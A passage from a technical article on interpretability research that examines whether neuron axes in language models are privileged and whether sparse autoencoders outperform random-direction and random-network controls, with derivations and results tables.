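That left the optimiser, Adam. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights. Suppose a layer reads from the stream through a matrix $W$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $G$. If we rotate the stream by $Q$, the layer needs $WQ^\top$ to compute the same function, and its gradient becomes $GQ^\top$. The updated matrix is

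$$WQ^\top - \eta\, GQ^\top = (W - \eta G)Q^\top,$$

which is the old update, rotated. The same is true of the matrices that write to the stream. So if the initial weights are Gaussian with equal variances, and we ignore LayerNorm and rounding, SGD is exactly as likely to produce a network as any rotated copy of it. It can line up with the axes only by luck.

Adam breaks this symmetry by scaling each entry of the gradient separately. Its first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the entries, so a gradient of $(3, 4)$ gives a step along $(1, 1)$. If we first rotate the coordinates so that the gradient is $(5, 0)$, Adam steps along $(1, 0)$, which is $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the original coordinates. The step's direction therefore depends on the axes. The inserted rotations removed the effect because Adam's scaling no longer favoured one set of axes shared by different layers.

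Elhage, Lasenby and Olah called their conclusion provisional because they had reached it by elimination. In 2024, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus compared the optimizers directly by training small language models with Adam and with SGD. The Adam model's residual stream coordinates had large excess kurtosis, while the SGD model's had almost none. Along with the symmetry argument, this makes a strong case that Adam is responsible, at least in small models. The same comparison is difficult at scale because large transformers are hard to train with plain SGD.

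The symmetry argument shows that Adam can favour the axes, but it does not explain why a few coordinates become very large. It also suggests that the alignment would survive a later switch to SGD, because SGD treats all directions alike and so would not push the features off the axes.

### Axes that brains and networks share

In 2024, Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues extended the question to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. Many measures of similarity between two neural systems use only the geometry of their responses, such as the distances between responses to different stimuli. A rotation leaves this geometry unchanged, so these measures cannot detect which axes the neurons occupy. Khosla and colleagues used measures that depend on the axes to test whether the tuning of individual units in one system lined up with that of units in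 another.

In both vision and hearing, brains and convolutional networks consistently favoured certain axes, and the networks' axes were aligned with those in the sensory cortex. This is better evidence of meaningful axes than the kurtosis test, because an oddity of one network's training would not normally recur in a brain. Khosla and colleagues also found that favouring certain axes can reduce the amount of wiring needed, which they offer as a reason for the preference. A later neuron that uses one particular feature can connect to a few cells that carry it, whereas in a rotated code it would have to connect to a great many.

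Alignment can be well above that of a random rotation and still be far from complete. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* found that even wide image networks did not converge on a single basis when trained from different random weights.

### Are circuits sparser in neurons?

In language models, the architecture could privilege the neurons in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that apply an elementwise nonlinearity. Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because researchers considered these neurons too muddled to interpret. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda found that a single neuron accounted well for only 4 per cent of a sparse autoencoder's directions, and two to ten neurons for another 4 per cent. The other 92 per cent were spread over many neurons, but a kurtosis test still showed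 that the neuron basis was privileged.

Both findings can be true because kurtosis is sensitive to even a slight concentration of weight in a few neurons. For example, if one of 2,048 neurons holds 5 per cent of a direction's squared length and the other weights look Gaussian, the kurtosis across the weights is about 7.8, far above the 3 expected after a random rotation. But describing the direction by that neuron alone would leave out 95 per cent of its squared length.

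Arora and colleagues compared neurons and autoencoder latents by the size of the *circuit* each needs, meaning the set of units that accounts for a particular behaviour. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units by estimated effect, then tested the top-ranked units on 40 new pairs. They kept those units, replaced all others with their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They also did the reverse, replacing only the top-ranked units to see whether the preference disappeared.

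Earlier work represented the neurons by the MLP block's output, after the matrix that writes to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before that matrix, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons were still somewhat less sparse than autoencoder latents when the researchers ranked units by integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path between two inputs. When they used RelP, a newer method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones to compute the gradient, neurons were as sparse as the latents. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, in a model with roughly 459,000 neurons at every token.

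The factor of 100 does not come from comparing neurons with rotated directions, because the two sets of axes are not rotations of each other. The output matrix compresses 14,336 neurons into 4,096 coordinates and stretches some directions more than others. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the neurons do better because the nonlinearity makes their axes privileged.

A random rotation of the neurons would be a cleaner comparison, and it is cheap to run. Both ranking methods multiply the change in a unit's activation by a gradient. If $\Delta h$ is the vector of changes and $g$ the vector of gradients, the estimated effects add up to $\Delta h^\top g$, and

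$$(Q\,\Delta h)^\top(Qg) = \Delta h^\top g.$$

For a fixed $g$, rotation therefore keeps the total the same and changes only how many coordinates it is spread across. The original layer needs 200 coordinates. If the rotated layer needed thousands, that would be direct evidence that the neurons are privileged.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect neurons to differ from the residual stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that well-trained transformers at or near full capacity store extra features as overlapping directions in the stream but not in the MLP neurons, because the stream has more need for compression and overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, rotating the MLP neurons should reduce interpretability more than rotating the stream.

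### How clean are neurons?

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim for neurons. Cammarata had helped to establish the older view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. The essay treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate *poles*. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

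Cammarata argues that much of the apparent mixing of concepts in neurons happens because a neuron that detects one concept expands to detect related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might think the neuron responds to unrelated things, although its history explains how they are connected.

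The 90 per cent figure covers only neurons, with no matching figure for rotated directions. This is a serious gap because the percentage depends heavily on the method. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 classed about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata concedes that the new figure also depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as "one thing". If 90 per cent of neurons meet a standard, many random directions might meet it too, as happened in 2013. In a fair test, the same auditors would judge a mixture of neurons and rotated directions without knowing which were which.

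The companion paper is more quantitative. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. They report three main results:

- Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.
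- Most neurons had either a single computational role or one that mattered far more than the rest. To find the roles, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output.
- Descriptions written by AI agents let a judge model tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Simulating strong activations from the descriptions recovered 73 per cent of the restorable damage from removing the neuron.

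The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is a demanding test of a description because it requires predicting the response to new inputs. But someone might be able to do the same for a random direction, given a good description of it.

Tigges and colleagues come closest to a rotation test when they include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. None of the headline figures above is a difference from such a baseline, so they show that neurons are tractable but not that they stand out from random directions.

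For the first result, we can calculate part of what a rotation would do. After a random rotation, the coordinates of any high-dimensional activation vector are approximately Gaussian. The largest few still account for a disproportionate share of the squared length, because a Gaussian has some large values. The table gives that share, with a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution for comparison.

| Coordinates kept | Squared length held, rotated (Gaussian) | Squared length held, Laplace |
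|---|---|---|
| Largest 7.8% | 38% | 53% |
| Largest 21.5% | 67% | 80% |
| Largest 37.9% | 86% | 93% |

Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8 per cent of the coordinates, and the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. In a rotated basis, keeping that share would preserve only 38 per cent of the squared length. Such a small rise in loss would be surprising after removing so much, so their result probably does reflect something about the neuron axes. Squared length is only a rough guide to loss, but it would be simple to test this directly by rotating the activations, keeping the same number of coordinates, rotating back and measuring the loss.

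The other two rows come from a reply to Goodfire, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons and the largest 21.5 per cent. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000. The share fell and the number rose as model size increased in all four families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models.

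| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The reply does not compare neurons with rotated directions either, and the comparison could change the conclusion for the smallest Gemma model. That model has to keep 37.9 per cent of its neurons, but keeping the largest 37.9 per cent of coordinates in a rotated basis would retain 86 per cent of the squared length, so the result is weak evidence that the neuron axes are sparse. The evidence is stronger for the largest Gemma model, but still much weaker than for the figure of 7.8 per cent.

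That figure also depends partly on how the neurons are counted. The Goodfire test excluded the *shared expert*, a block that processes every token. inneratom-ai found that when the shared expert is included, the same model must keep about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the requirement to 12 per cent.

The reply also tested whether expert neurons are selective regardless of which tokens they receive. Their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but an expert only receives the tokens the model's router sends it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting of the tokens. Goodfire's model may behave differently, because its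 routing depends much less on which token it is handling. A rotation within each expert would account for the sorting, since the rotated directions would receive the same tokens as the neurons.

### What neurons write

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. An active neuron adds a positive or negative multiple of its fixed output vector $w$. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, so a description of what activates the neuron makes it look muddled, but its contribution to the output is the same in both cases.

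Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Moving an output gives stronger evidence than reading examples, because it tests how later layers use the output.

The 1 per cent figure again covers only neurons, and the equivalent figure for rotated directions is hard to guess. A random mixture of output vectors might combine dozens of concepts, in which case 1 per cent would be impressively low. But the mixture might also be so diffuse that no concept is recognisable in it, and then it too would rarely appear to contribute two. A useful comparison would therefore have to include how often neurons and rotated directions each contribute exactly one recognisable concept, as well as how often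 they contribute two.

The choice of text matters for all these studies. testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which documents Goodfire's results rest on, and proposes trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Neurons could be easy to describe on ordinary prose but not on such inputs. Testing neurons and rotated directions on the same unusual text would show whether any advantage the neurons have disappears there.

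## Do sparse autoencoders beat random controls?

A sparse autoencoder retrained on rotated activations would learn a rotated version of the same dictionary, so rotating a layer is not enough to test it. Researchers have instead replaced part of the autoencoder, or the weights of the network it is trained on, with random numbers. On several standard measures, trained autoencoders beat these controls by small margins or not at all, partly because a large random dictionary can reconstruct activations surprisingly well.

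### Why a large random dictionary reconstructs well

Suppose we want to rebuild a vector $x$ of length one from $m$ random directions in $d$ dimensions. As *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives, the projection of a random unit vector onto $x$ is approximately Gaussian with variance $1/d$. The largest of $m$ standard Gaussian draws is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m}$, so the best direction in the dictionary has a squared cosine of about $2\ln(m)/d$ with $x$. Subtracting the projection onto that direction removes this share of the squared length. If we repeat the step on whatever remains, the share explained after $k$ steps is

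$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\ln m}{d}\Big)^k.$$

Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, has 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionaries discussed below have 73,728 latents. At these sizes, each step removes 0.97 per cent of the remaining variance, so 160 steps explain about 79 per cent of isotropic data. A fixed set of 160 perpendicular directions would explain only 7 per cent, because the steps choose a new set of directions for every vector and a fixed set does not.

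The formula is too optimistic because it assumes a fresh dictionary at each step, although the best directions get used up. The counting argument from the section on building null models gives a firmer limit. There are about $10^{494}$ ways to choose 160 latents from 73,728, and even the best choice explains no more than about 73 per cent of a typical isotropic vector. This limit applies to trained dictionaries as well as random ones.

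This kind of pursuit is also not what a sparse autoencoder does. Its encoder computes all the projections in one pass and keeps the largest. The directions it keeps all lean towards $x$, so they overlap, and adding them up counts the same part of $x$ many times over. Let $c_i$ be the cosine between $x$ and the $i$-th direction kept, $w_i$, and let $S = \sum_i c_i^2$. The simplest reconstruction is $\alpha\sum_i c_i w_i$, where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. It consists of $\alpha S x$ plus perpendicular noise with a squared length of about $\alpha^2 S$, so the squared error is

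$$(1-\alpha S)^2 + \alpha^2 S.$$

The explained share of the variance is largest at $\alpha = 1/(1+S)$, where it equals $S/(1+S)$. The 160 largest of 73,728 projections have an average squared cosine of about $10/2304$, so $S \approx 160 \times 10/2304 \approx 0.69$ and the explained share is 41 per cent. For Llama-3-8B, with 4,096 dimensions and a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the same calculation gives 30 per cent.

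### Good reconstruction without the right features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and made each data point a weighted sum of about 20 of them. The autoencoders also had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

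They compared TopK with three other designs. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per input across a batch. JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each latent. Matryoshka requires the first part of the dictionary to give a rough reconstruction by itself.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding 3 out of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models, all four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

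An explained variance of 67 per cent is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the features. With 100 dimensions, 3,200 latents and 20 active, the one-pass formula gives about 61 per cent for a random dictionary on isotropic data. TopK's success shows that the features could be found, so the other designs failed because of how they were trained.

The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real networks. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a published benchmark with correlated features, and again found high explained variance but poor recovery in every design except TopK.

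### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues turned to controls that cannot fully learn them. They trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 500 million tokens of text, and then trained three restricted versions on the same data:

- A *frozen decoder* keeps its random directions throughout training. Only the encoder and the biases learn.
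- A *soft-frozen decoder* can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A *frozen encoder* keeps the random directions that determine when each latent is active, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

The random directions came from one of two distributions. *Isotropic* initialisation draws them uniformly from the unit sphere. *Covariance-matched* initialisation draws them from a Gaussian with the covariance of the real activations and rescales them to length one, so more of them point in directions where the activations vary most.

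Korznikov and colleagues used four measures, the first of which is explained variance. For interpretability, one language model described a latent from the passages that activated it most strongly, and a second used the description to predict which of 100 new passages activated it. For probing, they found the single latent that best indicated a concept, such as a text's sentiment or language, and measured how accurately it classified new examples. Random guessing scores 0.50 on both the interpretability and probing tests. For causal editing, they transferred latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave its language as French.

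The paper's headline figures compare the fully trained autoencoder with the best control on each measure: 0.85 against 0.79 for explained variance, 0.90 against 0.87 for interpretability, 0.72 against 0.69 for probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 for causal editing. No single control achieved all four of the control scores. The 0.69 for probing came from a strictly frozen decoder, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66. The table shows the mean results from three training runs, using BatchTopK with an average of 160 active latents.

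| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

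The strictly frozen decoder reconstructs much less well than the trained one. With isotropic directions, it explains 43 per cent of the variance in Gemma and 27 per cent in Llama-3-8B. These figures are close to the 41 and 30 per cent that the one-pass calculation gives for isotropic data, but real activations are far from isotropic, so the agreement may be partly luck. Matching the covariance of the activations raises the Gemma figure to 57 per cent, which closes a third of the gap to the trained autoencoder without learning any individual directions.

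Random directions do better on probing than on the other tests. The covariance-matched frozen decoder keeps 87 per cent of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. The procedure picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and as Korznikov and colleagues point out, with that many candidates some will track a concept by chance. The same search effect occurs in projection pursuit, which searches a continuous space of directions rather than a list of latents.

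On causal editing, however, the strictly frozen decoders keep only about a quarter of the trained autoencoder's advantage over an edit that does nothing. The score averages two parts: whether the targeted fact changes, and whether other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score zero on the first and close to one on the second, so the advantage is measured from a baseline of about 0.5.

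One failed training run supports this reading. A frozen JumpReLU decoder for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.50 on probing, but scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. In that model, and in a later layer of Gemma where every score lay between 0.49 and 0.52, causal editing scores could barely distinguish good autoencoders from useless ones.

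Across both models, three layers and two designs, trained autoencoders did significantly better than the random controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality, because each average comes from three runs. It is therefore too strong to say that the controls match trained autoencoders. The results do show that a good score on some of these measures requires much less learning than researchers had assumed.

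### How much can a soft-frozen latent learn?

The soft-frozen decoder is the only control that comes near the trained autoencoder on both reconstruction and editing, so a lot depends on how random it really is. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If $w_0$ is the starting direction and $f$ is any unit vector perpendicular to it, training can reach

$$w = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,f,$$

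which has length one and a cosine of 0.6 with $f$. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so 0.6 is far outside the range of chance. The decoder can do slightly better for a given feature by using whichever latent starts closest to it. The best of 73,728 random starting points has a cosine of about 0.09 with the feature, and turning it by 37 degrees raises this to 0.67.

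Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature being within reach of any decoder direction is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match but allows cosines of 0.6 or more for every feature. The encoder is also unrestricted. A latent can learn to detect exactly the right inputs and write partly along the right direction, while the leftover random parts of the active latents' decoder directions largely cancel.

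They also tried stricter limits. The table shows those results alongside the fully trained and strictly frozen versions. It includes the largest cosine a direction can reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting point.

| Minimum cosine with start | Reachable cosine | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
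| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0.00 | 0.430 | 0.562 |

Letting each direction turn by up to 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95) closes 62 per cent of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and the fully trained decoder, and 75 per cent of the gap in causal editing. Both measures therefore respond strongly to learned directions. Single-latent probing does not, since it scored 0.637 at this limit and 0.669 with frozen directions, a difference within the noise.

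Korznikov and colleagues hypothesise that the soft-frozen results reflect *lazy training*, in which the autoencoder makes small adjustments to random directions instead of discovering new ones. In one run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions were still near their starting points. The results are equally consistent with an autoencoder that learns real features imperfectly, because turning a direction slightly in a high-dimensional space can add a lot of information about a feature.

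### The same control on satellite data

The result is clearer in a test on satellite data that kept the decoder strictly frozen. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied autoencoders to AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre square of land as 64 numbers. With 16 of 1,024 latents active, the trained autoencoders left 2.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 22 per cent for the frozen decoder. The frozen decoder did better than the 16 leading principal components, which left 30 per cent.

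Training made no such difference to how specific the latents were. Benson and colleagues counted how many of 20 groups of land types, such as water or cropland, each latent could detect. Among the trained latents, 88 per cent detected at most one group, compared with 89 per cent for the frozen decoder. Both sets of latents were more specific than single coordinates of the original embedding, which detected a median of 12 groups, and principal components, which detected a median of 9.

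Sparsity explains both figures. A latent that is inactive on most squares can pass the detection threshold for a group only if it is active on at least 30 per cent of the squares in the group, or of those outside it. The average latent is active on 1.6 per cent of all squares, so most latents detect nothing, and 80 per cent of the trained ones matched no group. The control showed that the count favours rarely active latents as much as specific ones.

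### Autoencoders for untrained transformers

Another way to build a control is to keep the autoencoder intact and randomise the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for three kinds of random network:

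- the model at initialisation, before any training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place.

They also ran a fourth control on the trained model, giving each token a new Gaussian vector as its embedding every time it occurred. The word "house" would then have a different embedding each time, so the activations would contain almost no information about the text.

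A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder and then tried to judge whether the tokens that activated a latent were marked correctly in each example. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The Gaussian-embedding control scored near chance, so the method doesn't give high scores to every latent. Explained variance and other reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random networks, and often much worse for the Gaussian control.

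A network with random weights has interpretable latents, probably because it gives each token a fixed vector, and its layers change this vector but preserve information about which token it came from. The activations for a common token therefore cluster, and a latent can easily detect the cluster. One latent in a randomised Pythia model was active on "Stark", whether the text was about the town of Starkville or the film character Tony Stark. Such a latent is easy to describe, and the description accurately predicts when it is active.

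Heap and colleagues separated trained from random networks by measuring how many different tokens activate each latent. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, across its strongest examples, the *token entropy* is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

Token entropy is zero for a latent that responds to a single token, and $\log 8$ for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but tended to stay low in the random networks.

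High entropy alone proves little, because the Gaussian-embedding control also had consistently high entropy. Its latents were active on many tokens for no discernible reason. High entropy is informative when the latent also has a good description. Some latents in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions, whereas latents in the random networks generally had worse descriptions when they responded to more tokens.

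In 2023, an experiment by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic seemed to give the opposite result, with automated scores that clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that model size accounts for much of the difference, since their own random networks also scored relatively poorly in the smallest Pythia model and caught up with the trained networks as the models grew. Like Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found that many of the random network's latents responded to a single token, and they could make little sense of the others.

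The comparison with random networks also depends on the input. Heap and colleagues cite work on transformers trained on chess games, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A single text token is often a meaningful concept, so a latent that detects one token looks interpretable. But a useful chess concept such as a knight fork is a relation between several pieces, and there is no reason to expect a random network to represent it along one direction.

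These results provide little evidence about whether the latents of a random network are arbitrary. The network's activations are not spherically symmetric, because each token has its own direction. An autoencoder that finds those directions has found real structure in the data, although the network didn't learn that structure.

### A task where the random dictionary loses

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, report a task on which learned latents do much better than random ones. The task is to match items that mean the same thing in different formal systems, such as a theorem written for the proof assistant Lean 4 and the same theorem written for HOL Light. Their method has four steps:

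1. Feed each item to Gemma-2-9B and record its activations in layer 20.
2. Convert these into latent activations with a published autoencoder of 131,072 latents, and average them over the item's tokens.
3. Multiply each latent by a weight that is high if few items activate it and zero if nearly all do.
4. Rank the candidates by the cosine between their weighted latent activations and those of the item to be matched.

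As a control, Yang and colleagues replaced the encoder with random directions and gave all latents one shared threshold, chosen to keep the average number of active latents close to the real encoder's (123 against 128). They wrote down in advance what result would count against the learned latents. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by the position of the correct match. It equals 1 if every correct match comes first.

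| Task | Random | Random, weighted | Learned | Learned, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.484 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.156 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.961 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.482 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Between two knowledge graphs (NELL to DBpedia) | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.976 |

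With weighting, the learned latents did significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The random latents did worse than the raw activations on every task.

The learned dictionary's advantage depends on weighting latents by rarity. Without this weighting, the random dictionary scored higher on 5 of 15 measures, including all three that matched foreign-language terms to English ones. Weighting greatly improved the learned latents' scores but had little effect on the random latents' scores, and sometimes lowered them. A plausible explanation is that a rarely active learned latent often stands for a specific concept that both systems share, whereas a random latent's rarity doesn't indicate anything useful.

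The control was probably weaker than it could have been. Yang and colleagues matched the average number of active latents but not how that number varied across tokens. Half of the tokens they checked activated 50 random latents or fewer, compared with an average of 123, and 11 per cent of the random latents were never active. Because the variance of real activations is so uneven, a single threshold lets a few latents dominate. Covariance-matched directions with a threshold for each latent, or a trained encoder with a frozen decoder, would be a stronger control. However, some of the gaps are so large that a control would have to perform much better to close them.

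Learned latents aren't always more useful in practice than random ones. Benson and colleagues tested whether distances between sparse codes could predict where a model of forest height would make large errors. On AlphaEarth embeddings, an untrained random code improved on the original embedding as much as the trained autoencoder did. On Tessera embeddings, the random code gave about a third of the trained autoencoder's improvement.

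### What each control tests

These studies randomise different things, so scoring the same as the trained autoencoder means something different in each. The last row of the table adds the spherical null for comparison.

| Control | What is random | What a tie would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Directions the latents write | The score does not require learned decoder directions |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Starting directions | Limited turns from random directions are enough |
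| Frozen encoder | Directions that activate the latents | The score does not require learning when latents should be active |
| Random transformer | The network's weights | The score does not depend on what the network learned |
| Gaussian embeddings | Each occurrence of each token | The scoring method rewards latents unrelated to the text |
| Random encoder with a threshold | The whole sparse code | Sparsity is enough for the task |
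| Spherical null | Direction of each whitened activation | Lengths and covariance are enough for the score |

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new autoencoder design train all three frozen controls on the same data and evaluate them on the same measures. They suggest using covariance-matched directions for the frozen decoder and isotropic ones for the other two controls. They also suggest repeating the training runs where possible and judging each measure separately instead of giving one overall pass or fail. They criticise the evaluation methods but do not reject sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues call for routine comparisons with randomised networks and for better measures of how abstract a latent is. Benson and colleagues want researchers to report a frozen-decoder score next to every interpretability score for individual latents.

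None of these controls shows whether the activations have preferred directions. A frozen decoder still works with the real activations, and its trained encoder can exploit any special directions they contain, so a tie doesn't imply that the data are spherical. Beating a frozen decoder doesn't rule out a spherical null either. If activations had no structure except a few directions of high variance, a trained dictionary would move towards those directions and easily beat isotropic random ones.

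Training on spherical surrogates would test directly for preferred directions. A brief search of papers published since mid-2025 found none that did this with sparse autoencoders or ICA, though one may exist. The closest experiment discussed here is a side experiment by Heap and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on artificial data built from sparse features and on Gaussian data with the same mean and variance. At equal explained variance, the codes for the sparse data were much sparser than those for the Gaussian data. The difference was smaller between GloVe word vectors, an older kind of word embedding, and their Gaussian counterparts.

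Heap and colleagues found that most of the difference between the two artificial data sets disappeared when both were first passed through a small random network with a ReLU layer, because the network's outputs could be coded fairly sparsely even when its inputs were Gaussian. Some of the sparsity in real activations could therefore come from the architecture alone. That sparsity would count as structure in a comparison with a surrogate built from the activations, but not in a comparison with a random network, so the two controls complement each other.

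The simplest null, an isotropic Gaussian, can be tested without such a training run. The trained autoencoder for Gemma explained 85 per cent of the variance, above the 73 per cent limit for isotropic data. That limit does not apply to surrogates that keep the covariance and lengths of the real activations.

Explained variance may be the wrong measure for comparing real activations with surrogates that have the same covariance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in some models up to 99.9 per cent of the variance lies along the first principal component. A dictionary can then explain 99.96 per cent of the total variance and still miss a third of the variance outside that component. The surrogates would keep the dominant direction, so both they and the real activations could score above 99 per cent whatever other structure the real ones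 had. Delisle and Tan train the autoencoder with the first component removed and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Comparisons with surrogates in models like these would need to do the same.

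## Where does the spherical baseline fail for learned activations?

The spherical model fits photographs well because contrast varies from patch to patch and features can appear at any position. A language model's activations only partly share these properties, so they can differ from a spherical null for reasons that have little to do with a dictionary of features. A layer full of real features can also look almost spherical, so a close fit to the null doesn't rule them out.

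### Normalisation can remove the variation in length

Most current language models apply *RMSNorm* to the residual stream before each attention or MLP block reads it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write it as

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|},$$

which gives every vector the length $\sqrt{d}$. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant called a gain. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) notes that the vectors stay on a sphere only if all the gains have the same absolute value. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so its outputs lie where a hyperplane cuts an ellipsoid, as *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes. One direction then has no variance at all, and a researcher has to drop it before whitening.

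Suppose the whitened activations also have constant length. The spherical null then spreads its points evenly over a single sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$, and the kurtosis of any coordinate is $3d/(d+2)$, the value found earlier for a randomly rotated vector. With hundreds of dimensions this is just under 3, so the null is practically Gaussian in every direction. The null for photographs was hard to reject because it had heavy tails, but here one heavy-tailed direction is enough to reject the null. The rejection is correct, because that direction does differ from the others, but many things besides features can cause such a difference.

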